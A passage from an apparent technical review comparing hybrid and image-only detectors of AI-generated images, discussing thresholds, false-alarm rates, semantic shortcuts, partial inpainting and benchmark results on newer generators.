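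AIDE and FusionDetect can be compared more directly because Amanzadi and colleagues trained both on the same 60,000 images. FusionDetect's mean was 8.4 points higher, although AIDE led by 5.5 points on GenImage. This suggests that a good hybrid doesn't need hand-built noise features, but the detectors also differ in their CLIP versions and classifiers.

A fair test would add DINOv2, a noise branch and a second CLIP-like encoder, one at a time, to the same frozen CLIP encoder. If the noise branch helped most on compressed images from new generators, that would be good evidence that low-level features contribute something a second general-purpose encoder can't.

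## Do hybrids stay accurate on real images when the generator changes?

They do, but so does any other detector with a fixed threshold. Most detectors score each image separately, so the score of a photograph doesn't depend on which generator made the other images in the test. If s(x) is the score of image x and t is the threshold, then

real accuracy = P(s(x) ≤ t) for a real image x

fake accuracy = P(s(x) > t) for an image x from generator g

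The generator g appears only in the formula for accuracy on fake images. Accuracy on real images can change only if the real images change or if someone resets the threshold, retrains the detector, or prepares its input differently.

In the OmniGen benchmark, Amanzadi and colleagues paired the images from each of 12 generators with the same 1,000 photographs from the website Unsplash, so changing the generator can't change a detector's accuracy on real images. One detector labelled 94.5% of the photographs correctly in all 12 tests, while its accuracy on generated images ranged from 3.9% to 96.6%. Several others also had constant accuracy on the photographs. For a few detectors, the published accuracy on the photographs does vary, in one case from 35.7% to 97.8%, so something else in the procedure must have differed between the tests.

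A new generator changes how much users can trust an alarm. Suppose a website checks 100,000 images, 1% of them generated, with a detector that correctly labels 98% of real images. It catches 95% of fakes from the generator used in its training and 40% of fakes from a new one.

| | Training generator | New generator |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images caught | 950 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 |
| Real images wrongly flagged | 1,980 of 99,000 | 1,980 of 99,000 |
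| Real accuracy | 98% | 98% |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 32% | 17% |

A photographer faces the same 2% risk of a false alarm in both cases. But a moderator who reviews the alarms will find that 83% are wrong, up from 68%, and may conclude that the detector has become worse on real images.

### Five image-only detectors and a new art generator

Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026) tested this situation with real data in *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*. They trained linear probes on five frozen image encoders, using 35,000 human artworks and 70,000 images from Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion 2.1. For each probe, they chose the threshold that gave the best balanced accuracy on separate validation images and kept it fixed.

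The new generator was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which has a different architecture. The team derived a prompt from each of 10,000 human works in ten styles, which they had kept out of training, and generated 10,000 images from the prompts. The real and generated images therefore had similar subjects and styles.

| Encoder | Human works flagged, old test | Human works flagged, new test | Generated images missed, old generators | Generated images missed, new generator | AUC on new generator |
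|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32% | 0.19% | 0.30% | 43.24% | 0.966 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 2.71% | 2.70% | 2.75% | 44.44% | 0.926 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 4.35% | 4.33% | 5.18% | 52.55% | 0.880 |
| ResNet-50 | 3.50% | 3.70% | 3.77% | 53.81% | 0.878 |
| ResNet-18 | 7.68% | 8.17% | 7.12% | 58.07% | 0.796 |

Accuracy on real images hardly changed for any of the five detectors. The two tests used different human works from the same collection, which is enough to explain changes of half a point or less. But when the generator changed, all five went from missing less than 8% of generated images to missing more than 43%. An image-only detector can evidently keep nearly the same accuracy on real images while missing many more images from a new generator.

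The failure also depended on art style. On average, the five detectors correctly identified 75.8% of fake images in the style of ukiyo-e, the Japanese woodblock tradition, but only 33.7% of those in the style of realism.

### What would a lower threshold cost?

The CLIP probe missed 43% of the new images, which scored lower than the old generators' images. Its AUC was still 0.966 because the new images scored higher than most human works.

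The published figures imply that, on average, a missed image scored higher than roughly 92% of the human works. An AUC of 0.966 means that the human work scores higher in 3.4% of random pairs of one human work and one generated image. Almost all of these pairs must involve a missed image, because very few human works score above the threshold. Missed images make up 43.2% of the generated ones, so on average a missed image scored lower than about 8% of the human works (3.4 / 43.2).

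Lowering the threshold would catch many of these images but cause more false alarms. The table gives estimates of this trade-off, based on the assumption that the scores of human and generated works each follow a normal distribution on some common scale. Under that assumption, the CLIP probe's fake accuracy, false positive rate and AUC determine the whole trade-off. The last column is for a set of images of which 1% are generated, as in the earlier example.

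| Fake accuracy on the new generator | Human works wrongly flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 57% (published result) | 0.19% | 75% |
| 80% (estimate) | about 2.5% | about 24% |
| 90% (estimate) | about 9% | about 9% |

Catching 90% of the fakes would mean wrongly flagging about 900 of the 10,000 human works instead of 19. A museum that screens a few suspicious purchases might accept this, but a website that checks every upload by human artists probably would not. Both would also need images from the new generator to set the threshold.

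Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, measured how much a new threshold helps. They start from the assumption that a new generator changes the scores of generated images but leaves those of real images roughly where they were. Their method takes 100 labelled images from the test data, estimates a smooth distribution of scores for each class, and chooses the threshold α that minimises

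P(score > α | real) + P(score ≤ α | generated)

The detector itself stays the same. The table shows overall accuracy before and after, averaged over the generators in two benchmarks. RINE and Effort are image-only detectors built on CLIP, like UniFD.

| Detector | AIGCDetectBenchmark, before | After | GenImage, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE (hybrid) | 92.80% | 94.42% | 88.17% | 93.25% |
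| RINE (image-only) | 86.77% | 94.56% | 81.78% | 97.94% |
| Effort (image-only) | 79.35% | 89.48% | 91.41% | 96.64% |
| UniFD (image-only) | 78.43% | 86.35% | 77.05% | 82.37% |

Before the adjustment, AIDE led RINE by 6 points on both benchmarks. Afterwards, the two were level on AIGCDetectBenchmark, and RINE led by almost 5 points on GenImage. Much of the hybrid's advantage came from a threshold that happened to suit the new generators. A label-free version of the method gave a similar result on GenImage, where RINE scored 97.59% and AIDE scored 91.10%.

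Yang and colleagues give only overall accuracy for these tests, but lowering the threshold to catch more generated images can only reduce accuracy on real images or leave it unchanged. Accuracy on real images can't have fallen far for RINE on GenImage. With equal numbers of real and generated images, an overall accuracy of 97.94% means that accuracy on real images was at least 95.9%. For AIDE, the same calculation gives at least 86.5%.

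### Eleven detectors on 25 test sets

AIGIBench allows a broader comparison because it reports accuracy on real and fake images separately for detectors trained on the same images. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained 11 detectors on 144,000 real and generated images. The generated ones came from ProGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.4. They tested the detectors on 25 sets of images, including face swaps and pictures from social media. The table shows average results for four of the detectors, first on the original images and then after heavy JPEG compression (quality 50). CLIPDetection is another name for UniFD. SAFE is an image-only detector that crops images instead of shrinking them.

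| Detector | Real accuracy | Fake accuracy | Real accuracy, compressed | Fake accuracy, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE (hybrid) | 88.1% | 67.0% | 98.9% | 1.5% |
| SAFE (image-only) | 96.8% | 63.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| CLIPDetection (image-only) | 73.3% | 71.5% | 91.1% | 33.0% |
| ResNet-50 (image-only) | 95.7% | 27.9% | 100.0% | 0.1% |

On the original images, the hybrid, AIDE, was less accurate on real images than two of the three image-only detectors. It wrongly flagged 11.9% of real images, compared with 3.2% for the image-only detector SAFE, but caught 4 percentage points more of the generated images. SAFE and AIDE had almost the same average precision (82.6% and 82.7%).

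AIDE's accuracy on real images also varied more than SAFE's. It ranged from 73.0% on the photographs paired with Midjourney v6 images to 99.9% on another set, while SAFE's stayed between 91.0% and 100%. CLIPDetection's varied most, from 48.0% to 97.9%. The tables list these results by generator, but the photographs also differ from set to set, so the change of generator may not explain the variation.

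Compression raised AIDE's accuracy on real images by almost 11 points, but this was not an improvement, because AIDE was labelling nearly every image real. Its average precision fell to 50.3%, about the same as random scoring, so resetting the threshold would not have helped. CLIPDetection's average precision fell less, to 71.6%.

Another kind of damage made AIDE less accurate on both real and fake images. When Li and colleagues shrank the images to half size and enlarged them again, AIDE's accuracy fell to 74.8% on real images and 27.4% on fake ones. It was the only one of the 11 detectors that became less accurate on real images in this test.

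Choices unrelated to text can change real accuracy by more than the gap between AIDE and SAFE. When the team cropped images for SAFE instead of resizing them, its real accuracy rose from 63.3% to 96.8% and its fake accuracy fell from 66.5% to 63.0%. Cropping also raised the real accuracy of FreqNet, an image-only detector that uses frequency patterns, from 65.9% to 84.6%, and lowered its fake accuracy by 3 points.

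Changes to the training images also had large effects. Adding rotated images to CLIPDetection's training raised its accuracy on real images from 73.3% to 86.1% and lowered its accuracy on generated images from 71.5% to 54.9%. Adding random colour changes to FreqNet's training images raised its accuracy on real images from 65.9% to 89.7% and lowered its accuracy on generated images from 66.4% to 36.8%. In both cases average precision changed by only 0.1 points, so the detectors ranked images about as well as before. Retraining had roughly the same effect as raising the threshold for calling an image generated.

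Without the figures for fake accuracy, any of these changes could pass for greater reliability on real images.

### Why do damaged and unfamiliar images look real?

A detector can learn two kinds of evidence: traces that point to a generator and traces that point to a real image. Rajan and Lee (2025), in *Stay-Positive*, separate the two in detectors whose last layer adds up non-negative features h₁, h₂ and so on, each multiplied by a weight w:

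score = σ(sum of wᵢhᵢ with positive weights + sum of wᵢhᵢ with negative weights + b)

Features with positive weights push the score towards "generated" and those with negative weights towards "real". The detector can therefore miss a new generator's images if they contain fewer of the traces it was trained to detect or more of the features it associates with photographs.

Compression can become one of those features by accident. The LSUN collection, which many researchers use for training, contains photographs that its creators compressed as WEBP files. Rajan and Lee trained one detector with LSUN photographs and one without. They tested both on 500 uncompressed photographs and 500 Stable Diffusion images, compressing only the generated ones. As they increased the compression, the detector trained with LSUN ranked the images less accurately. Leaving LSUN out of training reduced the problem.

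Picture quality can mislead a detector in the same way. Latent Diffusion tends to lose fine details such as small lettering, so a detector trained on its images may learn that fine detail means a real photograph. FLUX, a newer generator, preserves such detail better. The researchers passed 3,000 photographs through the autoencoders of both generators to get two versions of each. An existing detector trained on Latent Diffusion found less evidence of generation in the FLUX versions, and often more evidence that they were real.

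Their fix, which uses no text, is to retrain only the last layer and set every negative weight to zero, so that no feature can count as evidence that an image is real. This raised one detector's average precision on FLUX images from 57.25% to 99.33%.

Accuracy on real images fell when the researchers applied the same constraint while training the whole network, so they retrain only the last layer. The improved detector was still more likely to label a real photograph as generated after the photograph was enlarged.

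### What happens when the real images change too?

Users who encounter a new generator will often encounter new kinds of real images too. Amanzadi and colleagues' detailed results show how their hybrid, FusionDetect, performs on different kinds of real images. The real images in GenImage are photographs from ImageNet. ImagiNet adds faces, paintings and anime drawings, and Chameleon uses photographs from Unsplash.

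Each cell in the table gives accuracy on real images, then on fake images. "Retrained" means the team trained the detector on the same 60,000 images as FusionDetect, and "released" means they used the detector's published weights. BiLoRA is a vision-language model adapted to describe each image as "real" or "fake". DNF examines a diffusion model's estimate of the noise in an image.

| Detector | GenImage | ImagiNet | Chameleon |
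|---|---|---|---|
| FusionDetect (hybrid) | 96.95 / 68.12 | 91.50 / 72.26 | 94.23 / 51.11 |
| AIDE, retrained (hybrid) | 99.35 / 77.67 | 98.46 / 40.10 | 99.93 / 6.10 |
| LASTED, retrained (hybrid) | 92.21 / 54.55 | 94.49 / 54.12 | 94.99 / 45.93 |
| LASTED, released (hybrid) | 90.83 / 95.13 | 73.18 / 52.50 | 61.25 / 16.12 |
| BiLoRA, released (hybrid) | 99.71 / 22.75 | 40.76 / 72.36 | 62.68 / 34.38 |
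| UniFD, retrained (image-only) | 93.25 / 54.33 | 89.53 / 58.53 | 75.63 / 53.49 |
| SSP, retrained (image-only) | 97.25 / 89.43 | 94.98 / 61.00 | 99.80 / 5.85 |
| DNF, retrained (image-only) | 100.00 / 55.80 | 99.80 / 49.04 | 100.00 / 6.26 |

BiLoRA shows that using language doesn't always keep a detector accurate on real images. It labelled almost every real image in GenImage correctly but wrongly flagged 59% of those in ImagiNet as generated. Its accuracy on fake images rose from 22.75% to 72.36%, so it was labelling far more images of both kinds as generated.

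LASTED, which uses text during training but not detection, has an accuracy on real images that depends heavily on its training images. The retrained version's accuracy on real images stayed between 92% and 95%, while the released version's fell from 91% to 61%. The retraining data included images related to all three benchmarks, so the retrained version may be less stable on images from unfamiliar sources.

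AIDE was even steadier, but so was the image-only detector DNF. Another image-only detector, SSP, varied a little more than the retrained LASTED but stayed at about 95% or higher. On Chameleon, AIDE, DNF and SSP labelled at least 99.8% of real images correctly because they called almost every image real, and they caught less than 7% of the generated ones. FusionDetect made more errors on real images but caught half of the generated images in Chameleon, which makes it much more useful there.

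### Comparing false alarms at equal recall

Staying accurate on real images is therefore not a distinctive strength of hybrids. Hybrid and image-only detectors both stay accurate on them when only the generator changes, but when the real images change too, only some detectors of each kind do.

A more useful version of the claim is that a hybrid wrongly flags fewer real images than an image-only detector that catches the same share of generated ones. Testing this requires setting the thresholds so that both detectors have the same fake accuracy on the new generator, then counting how many of the same real images each wrongly flags. The tests above did not do this, but some of their detectors happened to have similar fake accuracy.

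| Test | Detector | Fake accuracy | Real images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | FusionDetect (hybrid) | 51.1% | 5.8% |
| | UniFD, retrained (image-only) | 53.5% | 24.4% |
| AIGIBench | AIDE (hybrid) | 67.0% | 11.9% |
| | FreqNet (image-only) | 66.4% | 34.1% |
| | SAFE (image-only) | 63.0% | 3.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 art | CLIP probe (image-only) | 56.8% | 0.2% |
| | ConvNeXt probe (image-only) | 55.6% | 2.7% |

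The best result for a hybrid is FusionDetect's on Chameleon. Trained on the same data as UniFD, it wrongly flagged about a quarter as many real images and caught nearly as many generated ones. FusionDetect uses no text, so text can't explain this result. AIDE likewise wrongly flagged far fewer real images than FreqNet. Its comparison with SAFE is less clear, because AIDE caught slightly more generated images but wrongly flagged almost four times as many real ones.

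The art detectors show that a better encoder can bring the same benefit without a hybrid design. The CLIP probe wrongly flagged 19 human works, compared with 270 for the ConvNeXt probe, and also caught slightly more of the generated images.

The choice of threshold can also change which detector is more accurate. *Fixed-Threshold Evaluation of a Hybrid CNN-ViT for AI-Generated Image Detection* (Khan and Jion, 2025) compares a convolutional network (CNN) with a hybrid that combines a similar network and a vision transformer, which is better suited to the image as a whole. Neither detector uses text. At the threshold with the best balance of errors, the hybrid was more accurate on art (89.74% against 84.62%). When the researchers raised the threshold until only about 1% of real images caused false alarms, the CNN was more accurate (71.28% against 58.46%). Their figures imply that the CNN then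 caught about half of the generated artworks and the hybrid about a quarter.

On photographs, with the same 1% limit, the CNN caught about 77% of generated images and the hybrid about 67%. These results are weak evidence about hybrids in general, because the art test had only 195 images and the photographic test used generators that were also in the training data. The results may also be unstable, since the CNN's AUC on photographs was 0.98 in a single training run but averaged 0.76 over three runs.

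The real images in such a comparison should match the generated ones in subject, format and quality. Otherwise a detector can do well by recognising compressed files or holiday photographs. *SynCred-Bench* comes close to a fair design. It tests detectors on 600 generated notices, receipts, screenshots and similar images, and on 450 real images of the same types, including scans, photographed screens and compressed copies. It measures how many generated images each system catches while wrongly flagging at most 5% of the real ones.

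This limit cut the average fake accuracy of 15 vision-language models from 31.2% to 10.5%. Without it, Llama-3.2-11B-V caught 86.3% of the generated images, more than any other system, but it also flagged 79.6% of the real ones. No threshold on its stated confidence met the limit and still caught any generated images. Claude Opus 4.6 already met the limit, so its fake accuracy stayed at 69.5%, and the commercial detector Hive kept 75.2%.

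Even this comparison is not quite equal, because systems that already met the limit kept their original thresholds. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 4.0% of the real images, while Hive flagged 0.9%. The systems also differ in far more than their use of language, so the results can't show whether text reduces false alarms.

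## When does semantic information make a detector worse?

Semantic information makes a detector worse when the real and generated training images show different subjects. The detector can then learn to recognise the subject instead of the traces of generation. This semantic shortcut fails when the subjects change.

Suppose a developer trains a detector on real holiday landscapes and generated portraits. The detector measures only fine texture. Landscapes have more texture than portraits, and for any one subject, real images have slightly more than generated ones. The table gives invented texture values.

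| | Real | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Landscape | 9 (used in training) | 7 |
| Portrait | 5 | 3 (used in training) |

If the detector labels everything below 6 as generated, it gets every training image right, but it labels real portraits as generated and generated landscapes as real. Its accuracy falls from 100% on the training images to zero on these portraits and landscapes, even though the generator is the same.

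In *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on images of real cats and generated dogs, using one set of features for the whole image. Its accuracy dropped sharply on images of real dogs and generated cats. Their own detector, which compares features of small patches with those of known real images, stayed stable.

Ordinary training sets are more balanced, and the effect can be much smaller. *Artifact Feature Purification for Cross-domain Detection of AI-generated Images* (2024) compared accuracy on ImageNet's varied scenes with accuracy on bedrooms, using images from the same generators. Accuracy fell by 3.1 percentage points for CNNSpot and 4.5 for F3Net, the two most stable earlier detectors.

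The obvious remedy is to match the subjects of the real and generated training images, but *BIAS-ID* (2026) notes that this has become difficult with modern text-to-image models. Some researchers instead make each generated training image by reconstructing a real one, which matches size and file format as well as subject. *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) warns that detectors trained this way still have a narrower bias, towards the artefacts of the reconstruction method.

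### Shuffling the picture

Another remedy is to scramble the training images. In *When Semantics Regulate*, Chu, You and colleagues (2025) cut each image into small squares and shuffled them. This breaks up the scene but keeps the texture and noise within each square.

This helped only one of the five detectors tested, a CLIP image encoder adapted with LoRA. The other four (CNNSpot, Xception, FatFormer and the hybrid AIDE) got worse or failed to train. The training images for all five came from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in GenImage.

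The team attributes the difference to CLIP's pretraining on images with text, which gives it a stable representation of content. This can't fully explain the difference, because AIDE and FatFormer also use CLIP. The comparison also included no encoder trained only on images, such as DINOv2, so it can't show whether text in pretraining matters.

The team's final detector, SemAnti, is image-only. It adapts CLIP's early and middle layers to shuffled images and freezes the deepest layers, which carry most of the information about content. The table shows its results on GenImage.

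| Version | Accuracy | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| No shuffling | 81.72% | 94.75% |
| Shuffling, all layers adapted | 89.66% | 96.05% |
| Shuffling, deepest layers frozen | 90.12% | 96.73% |

Shuffling produced nearly all of the gain, and freezing the deepest layers added half a point. Accuracy rose by 8.4 points but average precision by only 2.0. The unshuffled version already ranked most images correctly, so much of the accuracy gain came from scores that were better aligned with the threshold.

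The gains were largest on unfamiliar generators, as expected if shuffling removes a shortcut. Accuracy rose from 50.2% to 78.1% on BigGAN and from 78.6% to 91.7% on VQDM, a diffusion model. Accuracy on Stable Diffusion 1.4 itself fell from nearly 100% to 97%.

Accuracy depends heavily on the size of the squares. With the larger of two CLIP encoders, it was 94.90% on AIGCDetectBenchmark with 16-pixel squares and 80.88% with 32-pixel squares. The best setting is uncertain, however, because the paper gives two GenImage accuracies for the same encoder with 16-pixel squares, 85.88% in one table and 73.28% in another.

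### Subtracting the content

NS-Net removes the direction of a generated caption from the CLIP features. During training, it uses the captions of all 32 images in a batch, so it can remove up to 32 directions at once.

Yan and colleagues tested this step in their detector, NS-Net, with and without its other features (patch selection and a loss that separates the two classes).

| Version | AIGCDetectBenchmark | AIGIBench |
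|---|---|---|
| Adapted CLIP encoder | 81.2% | 71.4% |
| The same, with content removed | 85.3% | 79.8% |
| NS-Net without content removal | 87.5% | 80.4% |
| Complete NS-Net | 93.2% | 87.0% |

Removing content raised average accuracy by between 4 and 8 points. These averages mostly reflect accuracy on generated images, because all the real images together carry no more weight than the images from a single generator. The complete detector correctly classified 97.7% of real images on the first benchmark and 88.0% on the second.

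The team also added the step to UniFD. Accuracy on generated images from eight diffusion models rose from 66.8% to 80.7%. There is no matching figure for real images, so part of this gain could come from the detector labelling more images as generated, including real ones.

Effort, by contrast, preserves the main directions in CLIP's weights, which Effort's developers regard as useful knowledge, and trains only the rest. On AIGCDetectBenchmark, its accuracy was lower than NS-Net's (87.8% against 93.2%), but its average precision was slightly higher (99.7% against 99.2%). Preserving semantic knowledge therefore did not make Effort worse at ranking generated images above real ones, and NS-Net's higher accuracy came mainly from where its scores fell relative to the threshold.

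### Does fine-tuned CLIP still sort images by content?

*When Detectors Forget Forensics* argues that training CLIP to detect fakes doesn't stop it from grouping images by subject. The main evidence comes from face forgeries, where the subject is a person's identity. The measure is

gap = average cosine similarity for the same person − average cosine similarity for different people

A larger gap means stronger grouping by identity. In the encoder's final layer, fine-tuning changed the gap only slightly. It fell from 0.333 to 0.317 on the training collection, FaceForensics++, but rose from 0.385 to 0.398 on Celeb-DF v2 and from 0.392 to 0.413 on DFDC, neither of which was used in training. Images the detector misclassified had a larger share of their features in the directions that separate identities.

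These are correlations, and the direct test of cause and effect gave a much weaker result. It removed a fraction λ of the identity information from the features f:

f_λ = f − λUUᵀf

The columns of U are the directions that separate identities. Setting λ = 0 removes nothing, and setting λ = 1 removes all the information in those directions. The table shows how well a linear probe detected forgeries after each amount of removal.

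| λ | Celeb-DF v2 | DFDC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.4 | 65.7 |
| 0.2 | 67.4 | 67.0 |
| 0.4 | 66.9 | 66.5 |
| 0.6 | 66.8 | 65.8 |
| 0.8 | 67.8 | 66.2 |

Removing information improved the result by at most 1.4 points, and removing more didn't steadily improve it further. Identity information may interfere with detection, but in this test it explains little of the poor performance on new collections.

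The paper offers a reason why partial removal might work best. Let A be the harm from keeping semantic shortcuts and B the harm from deleting useful evidence along with them. If the total harm is roughly

(1 − λ)²A + λ²B

it is smallest at λ = A/(A + B). If shortcuts do three times as much harm as lost evidence, the best choice is to remove 75%. The paper assumes this formula and doesn't derive it, but the underlying point is reasonable, because content and traces of generation overlap in CLIP's features.

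The resulting detector, GSD-CLIP, uses no captions. It takes the 64 strongest directions from a frozen copy of CLIP and weakens them in the last four layers of the copy it is training. It weakens them more for images whose features lie mostly along those directions. Its high average on UniversalFakeDetect, mentioned earlier, is good evidence that the whole design works, but the small gains in the simpler test make it hard to attribute that average to removing content alone.

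### Do these findings contradict the case for semantics?

Semantic information usually doesn't make a detector worse, because a detector can use it in two ways. It can treat an image's subject as evidence of origin, for example by classifying a portrait as probably generated because it is a portrait. Or it can use the subject to correct its other measurements, for example by allowing for the lower texture expected in a portrait.

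Suppose the developer in the texture example now trains on real and generated images of both subjects. Average texture is 8 for landscapes and 4 for portraits. If the detector subtracts the subject's average from each image's texture, every real image scores +1 and every generated image −1, so a threshold of zero separates them. Knowing the subject makes the texture measurement useful, even though the subject alone doesn't indicate whether an image is real or generated.

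NS-Net works similarly. It needs a caption to find the content it removes, so its results support both suppressing semantics and using text.

The correction can't repair a badly matched training set. If the set contains only real landscapes and generated portraits, the averages are 9 and 3, and subtracting them leaves every training image at zero. This removes the difference between real and generated images along with the difference in subject.

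An image's subject can be useful evidence. An impossible scene, for example, suggests that the image was generated, whichever model made it. But a detector can get worse if it relies on associations between subject and origin that hold only in its training images.

Good results from CLIP-based detectors don't prove that semantic content helps, because CLIP's features contain more than content. NS-Net's projection removed most of CLIP's ability to recognise objects, yet detection improved, so the remaining features must contain useful traces of generation.

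Relying on low-level traces still involves a trade-off, because compression can damage them. Without compression, NS-Net led UniFD by 20.5 points on AIGCDetectBenchmark and by 3.6 on AIGIBench. With JPEG compression at quality 75, its lead shrank to 5.8 and 1.0 points, respectively. This fits the compression tests by Cheng and colleagues, in which low-level detectors declined the most.

### What if only part of the image is generated?

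Suppressing semantics encourages a detector to rely on traces of generation, but those traces may lie outside the fake part of the picture. Inpainting tools replace a selected region of a photograph. Many use a latent diffusion model, which passes the whole photograph through an autoencoder, so the areas outside that region also change slightly.

Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, tested whether detectors respond to the generated region or to these slight changes elsewhere. They inpainted 30,000 photographs and then pasted the original pixels back everywhere outside the edited region. This method, which they call inpainting exchange, keeps the generated content but removes the traces from the rest of the image.

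The table shows accuracy on equal numbers of real and edited images.

| Detector | Ordinary inpainting | After exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Corvi2023 (image-only, frequency traces) | 94.2% | 55.4% |
| DDA (trained on matched pairs) | 97.6% | 58.4% |
| Hive (commercial) | 91.4% | 54.8% |
| C2P-CLIP (captions in training) | 69.6% | 56.2% |
| DE-FAKE (hybrid) | 58.1% | 53.6% |
| CO-SPY (hybrid) | 54.9% | 54.7% |

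C2P-CLIP's performance dropped despite its training on tagged captions. DE-FAKE and CO-SPY dropped less only because they were already close to 50%. DDA trains on closely matched pairs of real and generated images, which should prevent a semantic shortcut, but it still depended on the traces outside the edited region.

Further tests separated the effect of the autoencoder from that of the generated content. The next table shows the share of images that each of two detectors labelled as generated. The figure for C2P-CLIP on untouched photographs follows from the published precision and recall.

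| Image | Corvi2023 | C2P-CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched photograph | 1% | about 26% |
| Photograph passed through the autoencoder, nothing generated | 91% | 68% |
| Ordinary inpainting | 89% | 66% |
| Inpainting after exchange | 11% | 38% |

Both detectors flagged real photographs that had only been passed through the autoencoder about as often as inpainted ones. C2P-CLIP flagged 38% of exchanged images and 26% of untouched photographs, so it responded somewhat to the generated region, but the autoencoder had a much larger effect.

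The generated regions were often small, with a median of about 4% of the image, but size alone doesn't explain the failure. When the edited region covered no more than a fifth of the image, B-Free, a detector designed to avoid such biases, scored 96.3% on ordinary inpainting and 56.0% after exchange.

This problem also occurs outside the laboratory, because some editing tools restore the original background themselves. Corvi2023 scored 58.1% on images edited with Photoshop's Generative Fill. Training on exchanged images only partly solves the problem, raising a CLIP-based detector's accuracy on them from 59.8% to 75.3%.

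### Documents, screenshots and other unfamiliar subjects

A detector can also fail because it has never learned what real images of a particular kind look like. DE-FAKE's large drop in performance on art was an early example. *SciFigDetect* found a similar problem with scientific figures, which existing detectors classified poorly unless researchers retrained them.

Images full of text are hard for low-level detectors, which may mistake the sharp edges of letters for traces of generation or fail to find the traces among them. For *TextFake*, Zhang, Miao and colleagues (2026) collected 10,000 real screenshots and documents in 28 languages, generated 10,000 images with similar topics and layouts, and tested existing detectors without retraining them.

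| Detector | Real accuracy | Fake accuracy | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE (hybrid) | 57.7% | 6.8% | 35.3% |
| CO-SPY (hybrid) | 89.9% | 28.3% | 68.2% |
| UniFD (image-only) | 71.8% | 52.0% | 65.6% |
| ResNet-50 (image-only) | 98.8% | 25.4% | 76.1% |
| GAPL (pretrained encoder) | 82.5% | 76.2% | 88.3% |

Neither hybrid performed well. AIDE's average precision was below 50%, which means it tended to give real images higher scores than generated ones, so no threshold could make it a useful detector.

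The generators were also new to most of these detectors, so the team ran a second test with only GPT Image 2, comparing its text-heavy images with natural scenes it had generated from MSCOCO. CO-SPY caught over 50 percentage points more of the natural scenes. AIDE did badly on both. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose vision-language model, caught 55.5 points more of the natural scenes, so being able to read the text didn't solve the problem.

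The paper also reports that accuracy falls as images contain more text. ResNet-50 scored 91.8% on the tenth of images with the least text and 54.5% on the tenth with the most. For Gram-Net, another low-level detector, the figures were 88.6% and 45.6%.

But the apparent effect of text density may come mostly from different proportions of real and generated images in the two groups. Both detectors label nearly everything real, so they score well on any group that contains mostly real images. If 90% of the low-text group were real and each detector had its usual accuracy on each class, ResNet-50 would score 91.5% and Gram-Net 88.5%, almost exactly as reported. If 41% of the high-text group were real, they would score 55.5% and 45.6%, close to their reported results. The GPT Image 2 comparison avoids this problem because it uses only generated images.

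Documents aren't always harder for detectors than natural images. *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) pairs 726 real images with 726 from GPT Image 2 and 726 from Nano Banana 2. The images are divided into natural images, structured images such as receipts and tables, and mixed images such as news pages. The table shows accuracy on GPT Image 2.

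| Detector | Natural | Structured | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTD | 85.64% | 83.17% | 78.76% |
| IAPL (image-only) | 77.77% | 67.19% | 66.16% |
| GAPL | 70.37% | 68.47% | 86.36% |
| PGC | 55.18% | 72.29% | 78.64% |

LTD and IAPL did best on natural images, while GAPL and PGC did best on mixed ones. Each score comes from only about 200 to 310 images, so gaps of a few points could be due to chance. PGC's 23-point gap is too large for that.

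IAPL's errors also varied with the subject of the image. It detected 43.94% of the generated images in the structured group and 89.89% in the mixed group. Its overall accuracy implies that it correctly labelled about 90% of the real structured images but only about 42% of the real mixed ones. A user who set the detection threshold using receipts would get many false alarms on news pages, even if the generator stayed the same.

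PGC's results need more caution. In a separate analysis, PGC wrongly flagged 80.6% of real natural images and missed 61.1% of images from GPT Image 2. These figures imply an accuracy of about 29%, not the 55.18% in the table.

The team's detector, SAP-DSP, has one branch for texture and another for edges, lines and layout. After training on half of the benchmark, its accuracy was 95.37% on natural images from GPT Image 2, 87.89% on structured ones and 92.42% on mixed ones. Without the second branch, accuracy was 5.2 points lower on structured images and 2.7 points lower on each of the other two types.

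## How do the two kinds of detector fare on the newest generators?

Hybrid and image-only detectors both miss many images from the newest generators, and the largest recent tests show little evidence that hybrids miss fewer. Vision-language models are a partial exception.

### A benchmark of 291 generators

In February 2026, Ren, Zhou and colleagues published the broadest of these tests, *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box*. They compared 23 detectors, which are released versions of 16 methods, on 12 datasets that together hold 2.6 million images from 291 generators. They used each detector as released, with a threshold of 0.5 and no retraining.

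The best method, Community Forensics, averaged 75.0% and the worst, CNNSpot, averaged 37.5%. Accuracy fell steeply on newer generators. These are averages over all the detectors:

| Generator | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| ProGAN | 87% |
| StyleGAN2 | 82% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 73% |
| DALL-E 3 | 31% |
| Midjourney v7 | 24% |
| Flux Dev | 21% |
| Imagen 4 | 19% |
| Firefly v4 | 18% |

The decline was uneven. A few detectors still caught nearly all the images from some recent generators, while many others caught almost none.

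No detector was best everywhere. The team compared the detectors' rankings on each pair of datasets, using a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The values ranged from 0.01 to 0.87, with a median of 0.52. Some versions of DRCT, an image-only detector trained partly on photographs that a diffusion model has rebuilt, moved as many as 18 places.

The abstract's headline figure of 75.0% is uncertain. A results table gives 78.0%, and the scores on individual datasets average 81% for the original release of Community Forensics. Two other releases, which the table leaves out, average 88% and 94%, so the best detector available was much better than the 75.0% figure suggests.

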